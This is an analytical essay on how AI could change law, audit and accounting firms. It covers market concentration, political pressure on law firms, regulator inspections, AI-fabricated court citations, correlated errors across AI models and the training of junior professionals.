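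The outcome for modest licensed work is the most uncertain. Licensing does not determine whether the qualified person works alone or for a chain, and ownership rules affect how easily investors can build chains. Fixed assurance costs would favour chains. The number of solo practices in each field, such as tax disputes or family law, would show whether work is moving to solo practitioners or to chains. The count should include solo practices that trade as limited companies.

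### When no professional is needed

AI may become reliable enough for clients to use its work without professional review. Law Gazette's *Do solicitors need a new type of insurance* discusses this in connection with Crosby, the start-up that reviews contracts at a fixed price, and says that insured but unsupervised AI output would not meet the professional and regulatory requirements for legal advice. Jake Sendar, who founded a company that makes AI for autonomous legal transactions, says that a firm offering such output would just be selling software with insurance.

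This is the row in the table of invented costs where $5 of computing replaces labour. The solo operator who rents assurance charges at least $105 and the large firm $55, and neither adds any professional work. The client could run the same AI for $5 and carry the risk. Suppose one job in 10,000 goes wrong and costs $200,000, an average of $20 a job. Doing the work itself would then cost a client $25 a job on average, less than half the large firm's price. A company with 5,000 contracts a year would expect one failure every two years and could pay for it out of its budget. A shopkeeper with one contract couldn't absorb a $200,000 loss and would gladly pay $55 for cover.

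On this reasoning, large clients would take such work in-house, and small ones would buy it from whoever sells insured AI output most cheaply, which might be an AI supplier or an insurer. Solo operators and large professional firms would both lose the work. The law would still require people for audits and court work, and clients might still want a person's advice on whether to sue a business partner or sell a company.

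Early evidence of this outcome would be an insurer offering to cover unsupervised legal or tax advice at a price per document, especially if regulators allowed it. Later evidence would be clients spending less on a type of routine work while neither the largest firms nor solo operators sell more of it.

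## What each outcome means for the concentration of power

Lawyers, auditors and consultants influence who wins in court, which companies' accounts investors trust and how governments run their departments. If AI moves more of this work to a few firms, or to the companies that supply the AI, those businesses could gain political influence as well as income.

### From market share to political influence

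Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways concentrated economic power can become political power. Large firms can lobby more effectively, companies that run AI systems can shape what people read, and people may invest less in the skills that also help them take part in politics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that the danger depends more on whether anyone can hold the powerful to account than on centralisation.

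Goldfarb questions the step from their model to politics. He writes in a footnote that, by the same reasoning, decentralising AI could bring "a new era of entrepreneurial democratic capitalism", and he leaves others to judge the link. His caution is fair because the model has no voters, officials or lobbyists, so each channel of political influence needs its own evidence.

Of the ways firms gain power, lobbying fits professional firms best. Suppose a rule change would raise a profession's yearly profits by $100m, shared in proportion to market share. A firm with 25% of the market would gain $25m a year and would pay for a campaign by itself, while a solo operator with 0.001% would gain $1,000 and leave the campaign to others. Bar associations and accountancy institutes solve this problem by collecting small fees from many members. Most American states still bar nonlawyers from owning law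 firms, so a profession of many small practices can apparently defend its rules, though many lawyers also support the ownership ban on principle.

Very large firms can have power without lobbying, because their collapse may do more damage than a government can accept. If PwC closed and its FTSE 350 audits went to the remaining firms in proportion to their size, the Herfindahl index for those audits, measured by fees, would rise from about 2,410 to about 3,160. Arthur Andersen collapsed after it was indicted in 2002, and a prosecutor who remembers that has a reason to be more lenient with one of only four large firms than with a firm that has many competitors.

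AI suppliers are much better placed than professional firms to control information. A law firm's memo reaches one client, but if thousands of lawyers ask the same AI system whether a new regulation is lawful, its answer could affect which lawsuits anyone brings.

The skills channel is the slowest. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research that links education to stable democracy, but they call AI's effect on civic life an open question. In law, a firm that hires half as many associates also trains half as many future judges, prosecutors and independent lawyers, and the shortage would take twenty years to appear. It would arise wherever AI does the junior work, whether large firms or solo practitioners dominate.

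### Thousands of practices, a few suppliers

A market of solo operators can still depend on very few companies. If 10,000 solo lawyers share a market equally, its Herfindahl index is 1. If half of them rent their AI from one supplier, 30% from a second and 20% from a third, the index for the suppliers is 3,800. A supplier that changes its prices or rules affects thousands of practices at once.

The payment records that Stevens used show that businesses spend more on AI, but they leave out Google and Microsoft, so they don't show how businesses divide that money between suppliers.

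A supplier's power over a practice depends on the cost of leaving. Suppose a solo accountant would need 40 hours, worth $200 each, to move her files and instructions to an equally good rival, and expects to stay with the rival for four years. Her supplier can charge up to $2,000 a year more than the rival before switching would save her money. If the move took five hours, the limit would be $250 a year. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list rules that would lower this cost, such as requiring that systems work together and that customers can take their data with them.

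Goldfarb argues that competition between models, including open ones, would limit this power. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can have this effect without being the best. Say an open model costs $10 a job to run, but an accountant has to spend 15 more minutes checking its work than she would with a rented model, and that time costs her $50. The supplier of the rented model then can't charge her more than $60 a job. If better open models cut the extra checking to three minutes, the most it can charge falls to $20.

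This argument is good on prices but weaker on information. A lawyer notices a higher bill at once, but she may never notice that her AI system favors one side's arguments. Competition also helps only a practice that has kept the ability to switch.

Suppliers may also sell to the professionals' own clients. Intuit already sells tax programs to both preparers and taxpayers. A company that sells law firms an agent for reviewing contracts could offer it to the firms' corporate clients too, and may already know from its billing which tasks lawyers use the agent for most. The main deterrent is responsibility for mistakes. Suppliers are therefore most likely to enter bookkeeping and consulting, which mostly need no licence, and standard contract work, where a large client can bear the risk itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention structural separation, a rule that keeps a company out of its customers'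 business, as one way for governments to limit centralisation.

Governments can put pressure on suppliers too. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons for excluding Anthropic's Claude models from its supply chain. A consultant who uses Claude and works for a defence contractor would probably have to change tools for that work, even though she had done nothing to attract the government's attention. She would lose some days to the switch, or the client if no other good model were available.

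### The executive orders against law firms

Professionals can also check the powerful, because people who want to challenge a government in court need lawyers. In March and April 2025, President Trump tested American firms' commitment to that role by signing executive orders against five large firms with ties to people or causes he opposed. He objected to Perkins Coie, for example, partly over its work for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. The orders suspended staff's security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and required agencies to review government contracts with the firms. The firms' clients also risked closer scrutiny when they sought federal contracts.

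One of the five settled and four sued. Eight other firms made deals before any order named them.

| Firm | Response | Terms or result |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Weiss | Settled six days after its order | $40m of free legal work |
| Skadden, Willkie Farr, Milbank, Cadwalader | Settled before any order | $100m each |
| Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman | Settled before any order | $125m each |
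| Perkins Coie | Sued | Judge struck down the order, 2 May 2025 |
| Jenner & Block | Sued | Judge struck down the order, 23 May 2025 |
| WilmerHale | Sued | Judge struck down the order, 27 May 2025 |
| Susman Godfrey | Sued | Judge struck down the order, 27 June 2025 |

The deals came to $940m of legal work for causes that the firms and the president both supported, such as helping veterans. Paul Weiss also agreed to end its diversity policies.

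The Justice Department appealed against all four rulings. It moved to drop the appeals on 2 March 2026, changed its mind the next day, and two weeks later got the appeals court's permission to continue. When the court heard the case on 14 May, the government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, relied mainly on the president's authority over security clearances, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026). He also argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect a firm's commercial associations, including its choice of whom to hire. Paul Clement, for the firms, replied that the profession's independence was at stake. The judges seemed sceptical of the government, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). The four rulings stand unless that court overturns them.

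Opposition to the orders extended beyond the president's political opponents. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group, told the court that the orders let the government pick winners in the market for legal services. It warned that a later administration could punish firms that had represented energy companies against environmental rules.

### Did size help or hurt?

Every firm in the table was large or prominent, so the episode can't show how thousands of small firms would have behaved under the same threat. It does show that size alone didn't guarantee resistance, since some of the largest firms in the world settled. For one of them, Kirkland, the financial cost was small relative to its size. Its $125m comes to about $31,000 for each of its roughly 4,000 lawyers, or 26 hours each at a hypothetical $1,200 an hour.

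A firm's kind of work probably mattered more than its headcount. Kirkland and Skadden both settled, and the big takeovers they advise on often need approval from federal agencies. Paul Weiss's chairman told staff that the firm could not survive a long dispute and that clients had said they would leave. Weil's collapse in 2026 makes that fear more plausible, because each partner who can take clients elsewhere has a reason to leave before the others do.

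Resistance turned out to be less dangerous than it had looked. Each firm that sued won a temporary order against at least part of the measures within a week of being named. By June 2025, eleven companies, including Microsoft and Morgan Stanley, were reportedly moving work to firms that had refused to settle. Meanwhile, several prominent partners left Paul Weiss to start their own firm.

Settling didn't end the pressure either. The American Bar Association (ABA), which is suing over the government's treatment of law firms, asked for communications involving Boris Epshteyn, the president's personal lawyer, who negotiated the deals. The Justice Department then subpoenaed the nine firms that had settled and four that had fought, according to a New York Times report quoted by Masnick, a fierce critic of the deals. The department wanted the firms' communications about the deals and depositions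 of their leaders. Some of the settled firms feared a new executive order if they resisted. In the autumn of 2026 the ABA was still trying to serve its subpoenas on Epshteyn, whom it accused of evading them.

Mergers can pass such obligations on. Hogan Lovells had made no deal, but it has now merged with Cadwalader, which had promised $100m of work. Hogan Lovells says the promise doesn't bind the merged firm. If it is wrong, a government could gain influence over a firm it had never threatened.

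The broader effect was that major firms brought far fewer challenges to government policy, according to a Reuters review of court records in mid-2025, although two that had settled, Skadden and Milbank, later joined some. Suppose a charity wants to challenge a regulation, and each suitable firm has a 50% chance of declining out of fear. With five suitable firms, the chance that all of them decline is about 3%, and with 50 it is practically zero. More independent practices would therefore protect the charity, provided they decide separately and a single threat doesn't frighten them all.

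### What a lawyer on her own could do

Mark Zaid, who has represented government whistleblowers for over three decades, is the closest there is to a test case. In March 2025 a presidential memorandum revoked his security clearance and those of others. He needs the clearance because many of his clients work in intelligence or the military. He sued in May, and on 23 December a judge blocked the memorandum as it applied to him, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*. The judge found that the government had probably punished him for his choice of clients, and that courts may review how it revokes a clearance even if they can't review its judgment about national security.

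An individual can win, but Zaid waited about nine months for relief, while the large firms waited days. Size explains only part of that gap. He sued over a clearance, where judges are most cautious, and even WilmerHale had two lawyers' clearances suspended during its case. But WilmerHale had hundreds of other lawyers who could keep earning, whereas a specialist without a clearance loses the core of his practice. Delay therefore helps the government most against its smallest opponents. The government appealed, and the same court heard his case with the firms' in May 2026.

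Solo lawyers can also fund a joint case through a bar association, as the ABA's members in effect did, or take clients whom large firms turn away. Abbe Lowell left a big firm in 2025 to start a small one that represents people the administration had targeted, including Zaid. AI helps with both options, since it lets a few lawyers do reading and drafting that used to take a department. But the ABA still relied on Susman Godfrey, one of the four firms that had sued, and the Justice Department has tried to have the firm disqualified, arguing that its lawyers might be witnesses.

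Fragmentation protects clients least in rare specialisms. Even in a market of 10,000 lawyers, few have both the security clearance and the experience to represent a whistleblower from an intelligence agency. Silencing a handful of solo specialists could leave such people without a lawyer.

### Staff who refuse

Employees of professional firms can also object from the inside. In March 2025 more than 1,500 associates signed an open letter urging large firms to stand up to the administration. Rachel Cohen, who organised it, offered Skadden her conditional resignation. Two colleagues resigned over the firm's deal with the administration, but none of these protests stopped the deals.

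Staff are a stronger check on wrongdoing that needs their help. To hide a loss in a client's accounts, a partner has traditionally needed juniors who prepare the figures and might report him. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If AI does most of the work and only three people know, the chance is about 6%. This is the case for worrying about firms that replace staff with AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig raise a related concern when they warn that people may lose bargaining power as authority concentrates. An employee whom software can easily replace risks more by objecting and achieves less.

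The calculation overstates the protection the old arrangement offered. People who plan a fraud tell as few colleagues as possible, and if only ten of the 50 know, the chance drops to 18%. Colleagues also influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent. Arthur Andersen had plenty of staff, and some of them destroyed documents about Enron.

AI could also make it easier to report wrongdoing. A junior employee with an AI system can search a year of transactions for a pattern she would never have found by hand, which fits Goldfarb's view of AI as a tool that amplifies individuals. Agents can keep a complete log of their instructions, but the log is useful only if someone other than the wrongdoer can read it. A supplier can also train its models to refuse to falsify accounts. That refusal applies in every firm that rents the model, but the supplier can change the rule, and a firm can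 switch to an open model and remove the refusal.

Goldfarb warns that wider access to AI also spreads the ability to do harm, such as through cyberattacks and misinformation. Solo practice is the extreme case. A dishonest accountant who works alone with a dozen agents needs no accomplice, so nobody in her practice can expose her.

Regulators could test how much staff matter for exposing wrongdoing. They could compare internal reports and tips per client at firms that cut juniors early and firms that cut them later, adjusting for differences in their clients. A fall in reports and tips at the early firms would support the worry only if wrongdoing itself had not fallen.

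### The four outcomes compared

The table summarizes these points for each outcome. Its entries are judgments based on the evidence above, and in that evidence only the executive orders directly test pressure.

| Outcome | Easiest target for political pressure | Main means of resisting | Who could refuse from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few large firms | The leaders of those firms | The firms' own money | Fewer staff than now, but still colleagues |
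| Many solo operators | AI suppliers, and specialists one at a time | Associations and joint lawsuits | Only the solo operator |
| Shrinking middle | The leaders of the largest firms | The largest firms and associations | Colleagues at large firms only |
| Clients do the work | AI suppliers and the client's own staff | The client's money | Employees who depend on the client |

The decline of mid-sized firms may be worse than it looks, because a mid-sized law firm can be big enough to run a long case against a government and small enough not to depend on fees from takeovers that need the government's approval. If such firms disappear, people with large cases against the state will have to choose between large firms that have much to lose by opposing it and small practices that can't staff the case.

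When clients do the work themselves, the check weakens for a different reason. An outside lawyer with 20 equal clients risks 5% of her income if she refuses to help one of them hide a safety report, while an in-house lawyer risks all of it. Outside lawyers aren't always much freer, though, since a solo operator with only two equal clients risks half. If a company's managers draft with AI and consult no lawyer, nobody doing the work has a licence to lose. When a large company brings most of its legal work in-house this way, fewer outsiders also see what it is doing.

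## What each outcome means for oversight

Regulators and courts check professionals, who in turn check others. Auditors examine companies' accounts, and lawyers answer for whatever they sign, including drafts by AI. The number and size of firms matter most to regulators. Whether professionals can keep checking companies and AI depends more on how many people still know the work well enough to spot a mistake.

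### Inspecting a few firms or thousands

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of American listed companies. Each year it inspects every firm that audits more than 100 companies, and it inspects the others at least every three years. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Inspectors look mainly for audits that a firm signed without enough evidence that the accounts were right. The table shows how often they found this fault, based on the *Staff Update* and the counts for each firm in Thomson Reuters.

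| Firms | Inspected | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | Yearly | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO and Grant Thornton | Yearly | 70% | 54% | 34% |
| Eight other large US firms | Yearly | 53% | 52% | – |
| Smaller firms outside the global networks | Every three years | 67% | 61% | – |

Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these rates don't describe audits in general. A fault means that evidence was missing, but the accounts may still be correct. The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body, makes a similar point in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026).

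Less frequent inspection doesn't seem to explain why small firms do worse. Inspectors also visit foreign members of the big international networks only every three years, and those members' rate in 2024 was 26%, the same as the combined rate for the six US network firms. They share a network's methods and training, which a small independent firm has to supply for itself.

Inspectors also learn much less about each small firm. The six US network firms accounted for 312 of the audits reviewed in 2024, which leaves about 490 for the other 165 firms, or about three each. If a tenth of a firm's audits are faulty, inspectors who review three at random will find nothing wrong 73% of the time (0.9³). If they review 64, the usual number at a Big Four firm, they would find about six faulty ones.

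Fragmentation would also increase the time inspections take. Suppose reviewing one audit takes 200 hours, and studying a firm's internal controls takes 2,000 hours at a large firm and 300 at a small one. Inspecting four large firms and 256 of their audits would take 59,200 hours. Inspecting 333 small firms, a third of 1,000, and one audit at each would take 166,500 hours.

CAalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026) reports that 863 of the 1,444 firms registered with the PCAOB did no audits of the kinds it oversees. American bar regulators, by contrast, oversee hundreds of thousands of lawyers in private practice and have no comparable inspection programme. They mostly act on complaints, so a solo lawyer whose clients never discover her mistakes may go a whole career without anyone reviewing her work.

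### When the inspector depends on politics

The Big Four's drop from 20% to 8% in one year is very unlikely to be luck. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of such a large improvement happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the trend since 2022 would have led to a rate of 17%. EY credits its result to a $1bn investment in technology and staff. The post suggests that a weaker regulator may be the cause. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget.

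The main clue that some firms may have privately persuaded the board to remove findings is the dates on the reports. All four Big Four reports carried the same date in 2025, but the 2026 reports were spread over nine weeks. The author admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved sharply, which fits either better audits or softer inspection. It would be better evidence if, in later years, companies whose audits passed in 2025 had to correct their accounts unusually often.

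Other signs of retreat are less ambiguous. Thomson Reuters reports that the PCAOB expected its staff to fall from 864 in December 2025 to 817 a year later. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* reports that the board completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27% fewer than the year before. In June 2026, the board proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

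Concentration makes such a regulator easier to influence. A Big Four firm has a lot to gain from getting a few findings removed and the money to fight for it, while a five-partner firm with one bad report will seldom pay for advice on challenging it. The law firm King & Spalding told clients in July 2026 that there had "never been a better time" to challenge the PCAOB's findings.

### Firms too important to close

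The Supreme Court overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction in May 2005, but by then the firm had no business left. Three months later, KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters. The Justice Department suspended the prosecution in return for $456m, since a conviction might have reduced the Big Four to three.

Later penalties have been easy for the firms to survive. In 2022 the SEC fined EY $100m, about 0.2% of the EY network's revenue that year, because employees had cheated on ethics exams and the firm had misled investigators. China went further in 2024, when it suspended PwC's mainland audit firm for six months over its work for the failed property developer Evergrande. Chinese regulators could do this partly because many domestic firms could take over the audits.

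A regulator can also punish individuals and leave the firm open, for example by barring the partner who signed a bad audit. This works less well if the mistake came from an AI system that the whole firm uses and no partner could reasonably have caught it. The remedy would then be to stop the firm from using the system, which might halt thousands of audits during reporting season.

A regulator can close a solo practice without harming many clients, but it has to find the misconduct first. Solo operators are unlikely to be caught, though the penalty may end their careers. A large firm is likely to be caught but can bear the penalty.

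### Court filings with invented citations

Courts have produced the best record so far of professionals failing to check AI. Language models sometimes invent court decisions or quotations, and lawyers have filed them in court. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court dealt with such material. The list had about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026 it had 2,184.

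Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people who represented themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. The people who represented themselves fit the outcome in which clients do the work themselves. They have no licence, so a judge can fine them or dismiss their claims but cannot refer them to a bar regulator.

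Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the size of the law firms in 114 American cases up to October 2025. Half of the firms were solo practices, and another 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers. This is weaker evidence against small practices than it looks, because many lawyers work in them. The next table leaves out two government offices and compares her counts with the most recent national breakdown, Carson and Park's for 2005.

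| Size of practice | Share of firms in the AI cases | Share of lawyers in private practice, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | 51% | 49% |
| 2–100 lawyers | 43% | 35% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 6% | 16% |

On these figures, solo lawyers appear about as often as their numbers would predict, and large firms appear much less. But in California, solo lawyers make up about 36% of lawyers in private practice, by a calculation from the State Bar of California's *Bar Brief 3*, and against that baseline they would be clearly overrepresented. The right baseline would be court filings rather than lawyers, because large firms do a lot of deal work that never reaches a judge, which by itself would make them appear on the list less often.

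### Conduct or detection

Charlotin's list includes an error only if somebody noticed it and a court then wrote about it. Charlotin warns that the list does not cover all fake citations. The growth in cases therefore reflects more use of AI, more suspicious judges and possibly more carelessness, and the count can't show how much each contributed.

Detection probably also varies with the size of the case. In a dispute over millions, the other side pays people to look up every citation, which a tenant without a lawyer can rarely do. That would hide errors in small cases and make small practices look better than they are. Large firms' errors may be hidden too, because these firms have more staff to find an error early and may resolve it with an apology before a judge writes anything.

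The Sullivan & Cromwell filing shows that rules alone don't prevent these errors. The firm's lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use AI, and they are taught to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026) reports that the errors still reached the court and that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found some of them. Pfefferkorn's sample also includes K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, each with more than 1,000 lawyers.

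Penalties are usually small. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 lawyers' cases, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. Only 116 cases led to a professional sanction. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour worth $300, an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of containing a fake citation, and somebody notices one fake in five. The expected fine for skipping the check is 0.05 × 0.2 × $3,000, or $30, so a lawyer who considered only money would skip the check.

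Suspension is a stronger deterrent, particularly for a solo lawyer, who loses her income when she stops working. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practice before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. The court said an earlier admission might have led to a lighter penalty. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that serious consequences were much less common among lawyers who promptly admitted the error.

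Courts are starting to hold firms responsible as well as individual lawyers. In Cook County, Illinois, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and her large firm $49,500 for 14 misrepresented legal points in one brief, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026). Responsibility is harder to assign when small practices share a case. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Delaware judge found three lawyers at fault over one brief but fined only two, because the third, the local counsel, had received it at the last minute.

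### The same mistake in thousands of practices

Lawyers who work separately usually make different mistakes. If they rent the same AI, they may all make the same one. Say 10,000 solo accountants each ask an AI system about a new tax rule, and each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of wrong answers is 100 whether or not the errors are related, but the spread around that number is not the same. If any two answers have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number of wrong answers is

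√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

where n is the number of accountants and p the chance of error. With independent answers (ρ = 0) it is about 10, so the total will almost always lie between 70 and 130. With ρ at 0.1 it is about 315, and with ρ at 1 it is 995, which means that usually nobody is wrong and once in a hundred rules everybody is.

Switching AI suppliers doesn't remove the correlation between errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models from many companies on standard tests and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, so the problem may grow as AI improves.

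*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same thing in legal questions. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but nobody could have known which one.

These tests have fixed options, and some wrong options attract everybody. Human lawyers might also pick the same wrong answers as one another, but neither study compares the models with lawyers. The figures still undermine one safeguard a solo operator might rely on, asking a second AI system to confirm the first.

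Correlated errors are also harder to detect. If a company's bookkeeping agent records revenue too early because its model misreads an accounting rule, an auditor whose agent runs on a similar model may approve the entry. A fake court case is easy to expose because it is missing from the legal database, but a misreading of a real case can go unnoticed if the lawyers on both sides and the judge's clerk all ask the same model.

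Four large firms that rent one supplier's model are as exposed to its errors as 10,000 solo practices renting the same model, unless the large firms build their own tests. Shared models have one advantage for oversight, because a supplier that finds an error can correct it for every customer in a day and, if it keeps logs, tell them which old answers to recheck.

### More work than anyone can read

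AI doesn't necessarily reduce the time it takes to check work. Suppose a company's ten lawyers have 16,000 hours a year for review and spend 20 minutes on each contract, so they can read 48,000 a year. AI agents draft 40,000 contracts this year, and their output doubles annually. The lawyers fall behind next year, and the year after that they can read only 30% of the 160,000 drafts. If 1% of drafts contain a serious mistake, 1,120 bad contracts go out unread that year.

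Auditors have long dealt with this by sampling. A random sample of a thousand contracts is enough to estimate an error rate of 1% to within about 0.6 percentage points, however many contracts there are. The company can use that estimate to judge whether its agents are generally reliable, but the sample would probably miss a single contract that accepts unlimited liability.

The company could have a second AI system read everything. Suppose this checker catches 90% of the errors it doesn't share with the drafting system, and none of those it does. If the two systems have no errors in common, the proportion of bad contracts falls from 1% to 0.1%. If the checker shares half of the drafting system's errors, it falls only to 0.55%. Human reviewers help most with the shared errors, so a company gets more from them by sending them the kinds of question that both systems get wrong than by spreading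 them evenly.

The little evidence on audit quality also suggests that people matter. PCAOB staff linked the larger firms' improvement in 2024 to more teamwork on site, more training for inexperienced staff, better supervision, and stronger central audit-quality teams. This list comes partly from what the firms told inspectors, and nobody tested which measures worked.

### Who learns to check

Reviewers learn by doing the work first. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that an employer won't pay to teach skills that employees can take to a rival. Law firms solve this by charging clients for juniors' work while they learn. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a firm that bills a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. If AI reviews the contracts, firms lose that income and need another way to fund the training.

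Garicano and Rayo model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. Juniors have no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so they do simple work in exchange. AI does some of that work, which makes juniors less useful and lowers the senior's profit. It can also make trained people more productive, which makes training more valuable and raises that profit. Rayo calls these effects "a race between the two" in an interview with Kellogg Insight (2026).

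The result depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training remains at least as profitable as before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI can make it collapse.

The number e comes from how fast a senior can teach without losing the junior. In a simplified version, a trained professional produces 1 unit a year for good, and a junior works for nothing but may leave at any time with what she has learned. With s years of training left and an interest rate of r, she stays only if she can so far produce no more than e^(−rs) by herself. Over T years, the senior's profit from her work, valued at the start, is

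T × e^(−rT)

This is largest when training lasts T = 1/r years. At an interest rate of 10%, that is ten years, and the junior starts out able to produce e^(−1), or 37%, of what an expert does. An AI that outperforms only people below 37% doesn't change this plan. If it outperforms everyone below 50%, the senior has to bring the junior to that level immediately, which leaves only 6.9 years of useful work to pay for the training.

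Suppose a trained tax adviser produces $300 of work an hour and a novice must produce $100 to outperform AI, a ratio of 3. If AI improves until the novice must produce $150, the ratio falls to 2 and training is at risk, unless the same AI raises the adviser's output to $450, which would keep the ratio at 3. No study has measured this ratio for any profession, and recruitment doesn't settle the matter because consultancies and law firms are recruiting so differently.

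James O'Dowd observed in Bloomberg Government that professional firms increasingly hire experienced people from industry. Hiring them fills a firm's vacancies but doesn't train anyone new. Suppose a profession has 30,000 qualified reviewers who each work for 30 years. It needs 1,000 new ones a year. If firms train only 500 a year for a decade, the profession ends up 5,000 reviewers short, or about 17%, just as the volume of AI work to check has multiplied.

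A market of solo operators would be the least able to train successors, since it relies on people who learned the work in firms. AI could also lead juniors to leave firms sooner. If a half-trained accountant can earn nearly a full income alone with AI agents, her employer has to teach her less or pay her more. Large firms have a better chance of recovering the cost of training, but only if they still want juniors.

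Juniors may also learn from AI, as participants seem to have done in the Minnesota trial. A firm could have juniors solve past cases whose answers it knows, or look for errors planted in AI drafts. Clients used to pay for training, so somebody else would have to fund these exercises, as governments in many countries fund the training of junior doctors.

### Rules since 2025

Most new rules put the duty to check on the professional who signs. In May 2026, Florida changed its court rules to require verification in each filing that the cited authorities exist and are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it, according to Vaquill. The American Bar Association's 2024 guidance makes a firm's managers responsible for its AI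 policy, which in a solo practice means lawyers supervise themselves.

Software can make such duties easier to enforce. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports a test in which GPT-5 caught 82.8% of faulty citations when it had access to legal databases and the web, nearly 20 percentage points more than without it. A court that ran such a check on every filing would treat solo lawyers and large firms alike. It would also learn what share of filings contain errors at each size of firm, which Charlotin's list can't show. The check would still miss about a fifth of the errors, and clerks would have to review any false alarms.

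Other regulators have licensed AI-based firms directly, as England's did with Garfield AI. Garfield's named solicitors make responsibility clear while the firm is small, but they couldn't read every letter if it sent a million a year. Since 2020, Utah has run a trial in which approved providers, including some owned by non-lawyers, offer legal services and report complaint data to the regulator. Checking outcome reports scales better than reading individual documents, but it misses harm that clients never notice.

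In audit, the PCAOB's new plan for 2026 to 2030 includes standards that match current audit technology and an overhaul of its inspections, with a $350m budget for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The SEC still has to approve the budget.

None of these measures tests the underlying models, where correlated errors begin. A regulator could give the three or four most popular systems the same few hundred legal or accounting questions every quarter and publish those they get wrong in common. That would cost far less than inspecting thousands of solo practices, and solo operators and large firms would learn where a human has to check the work.
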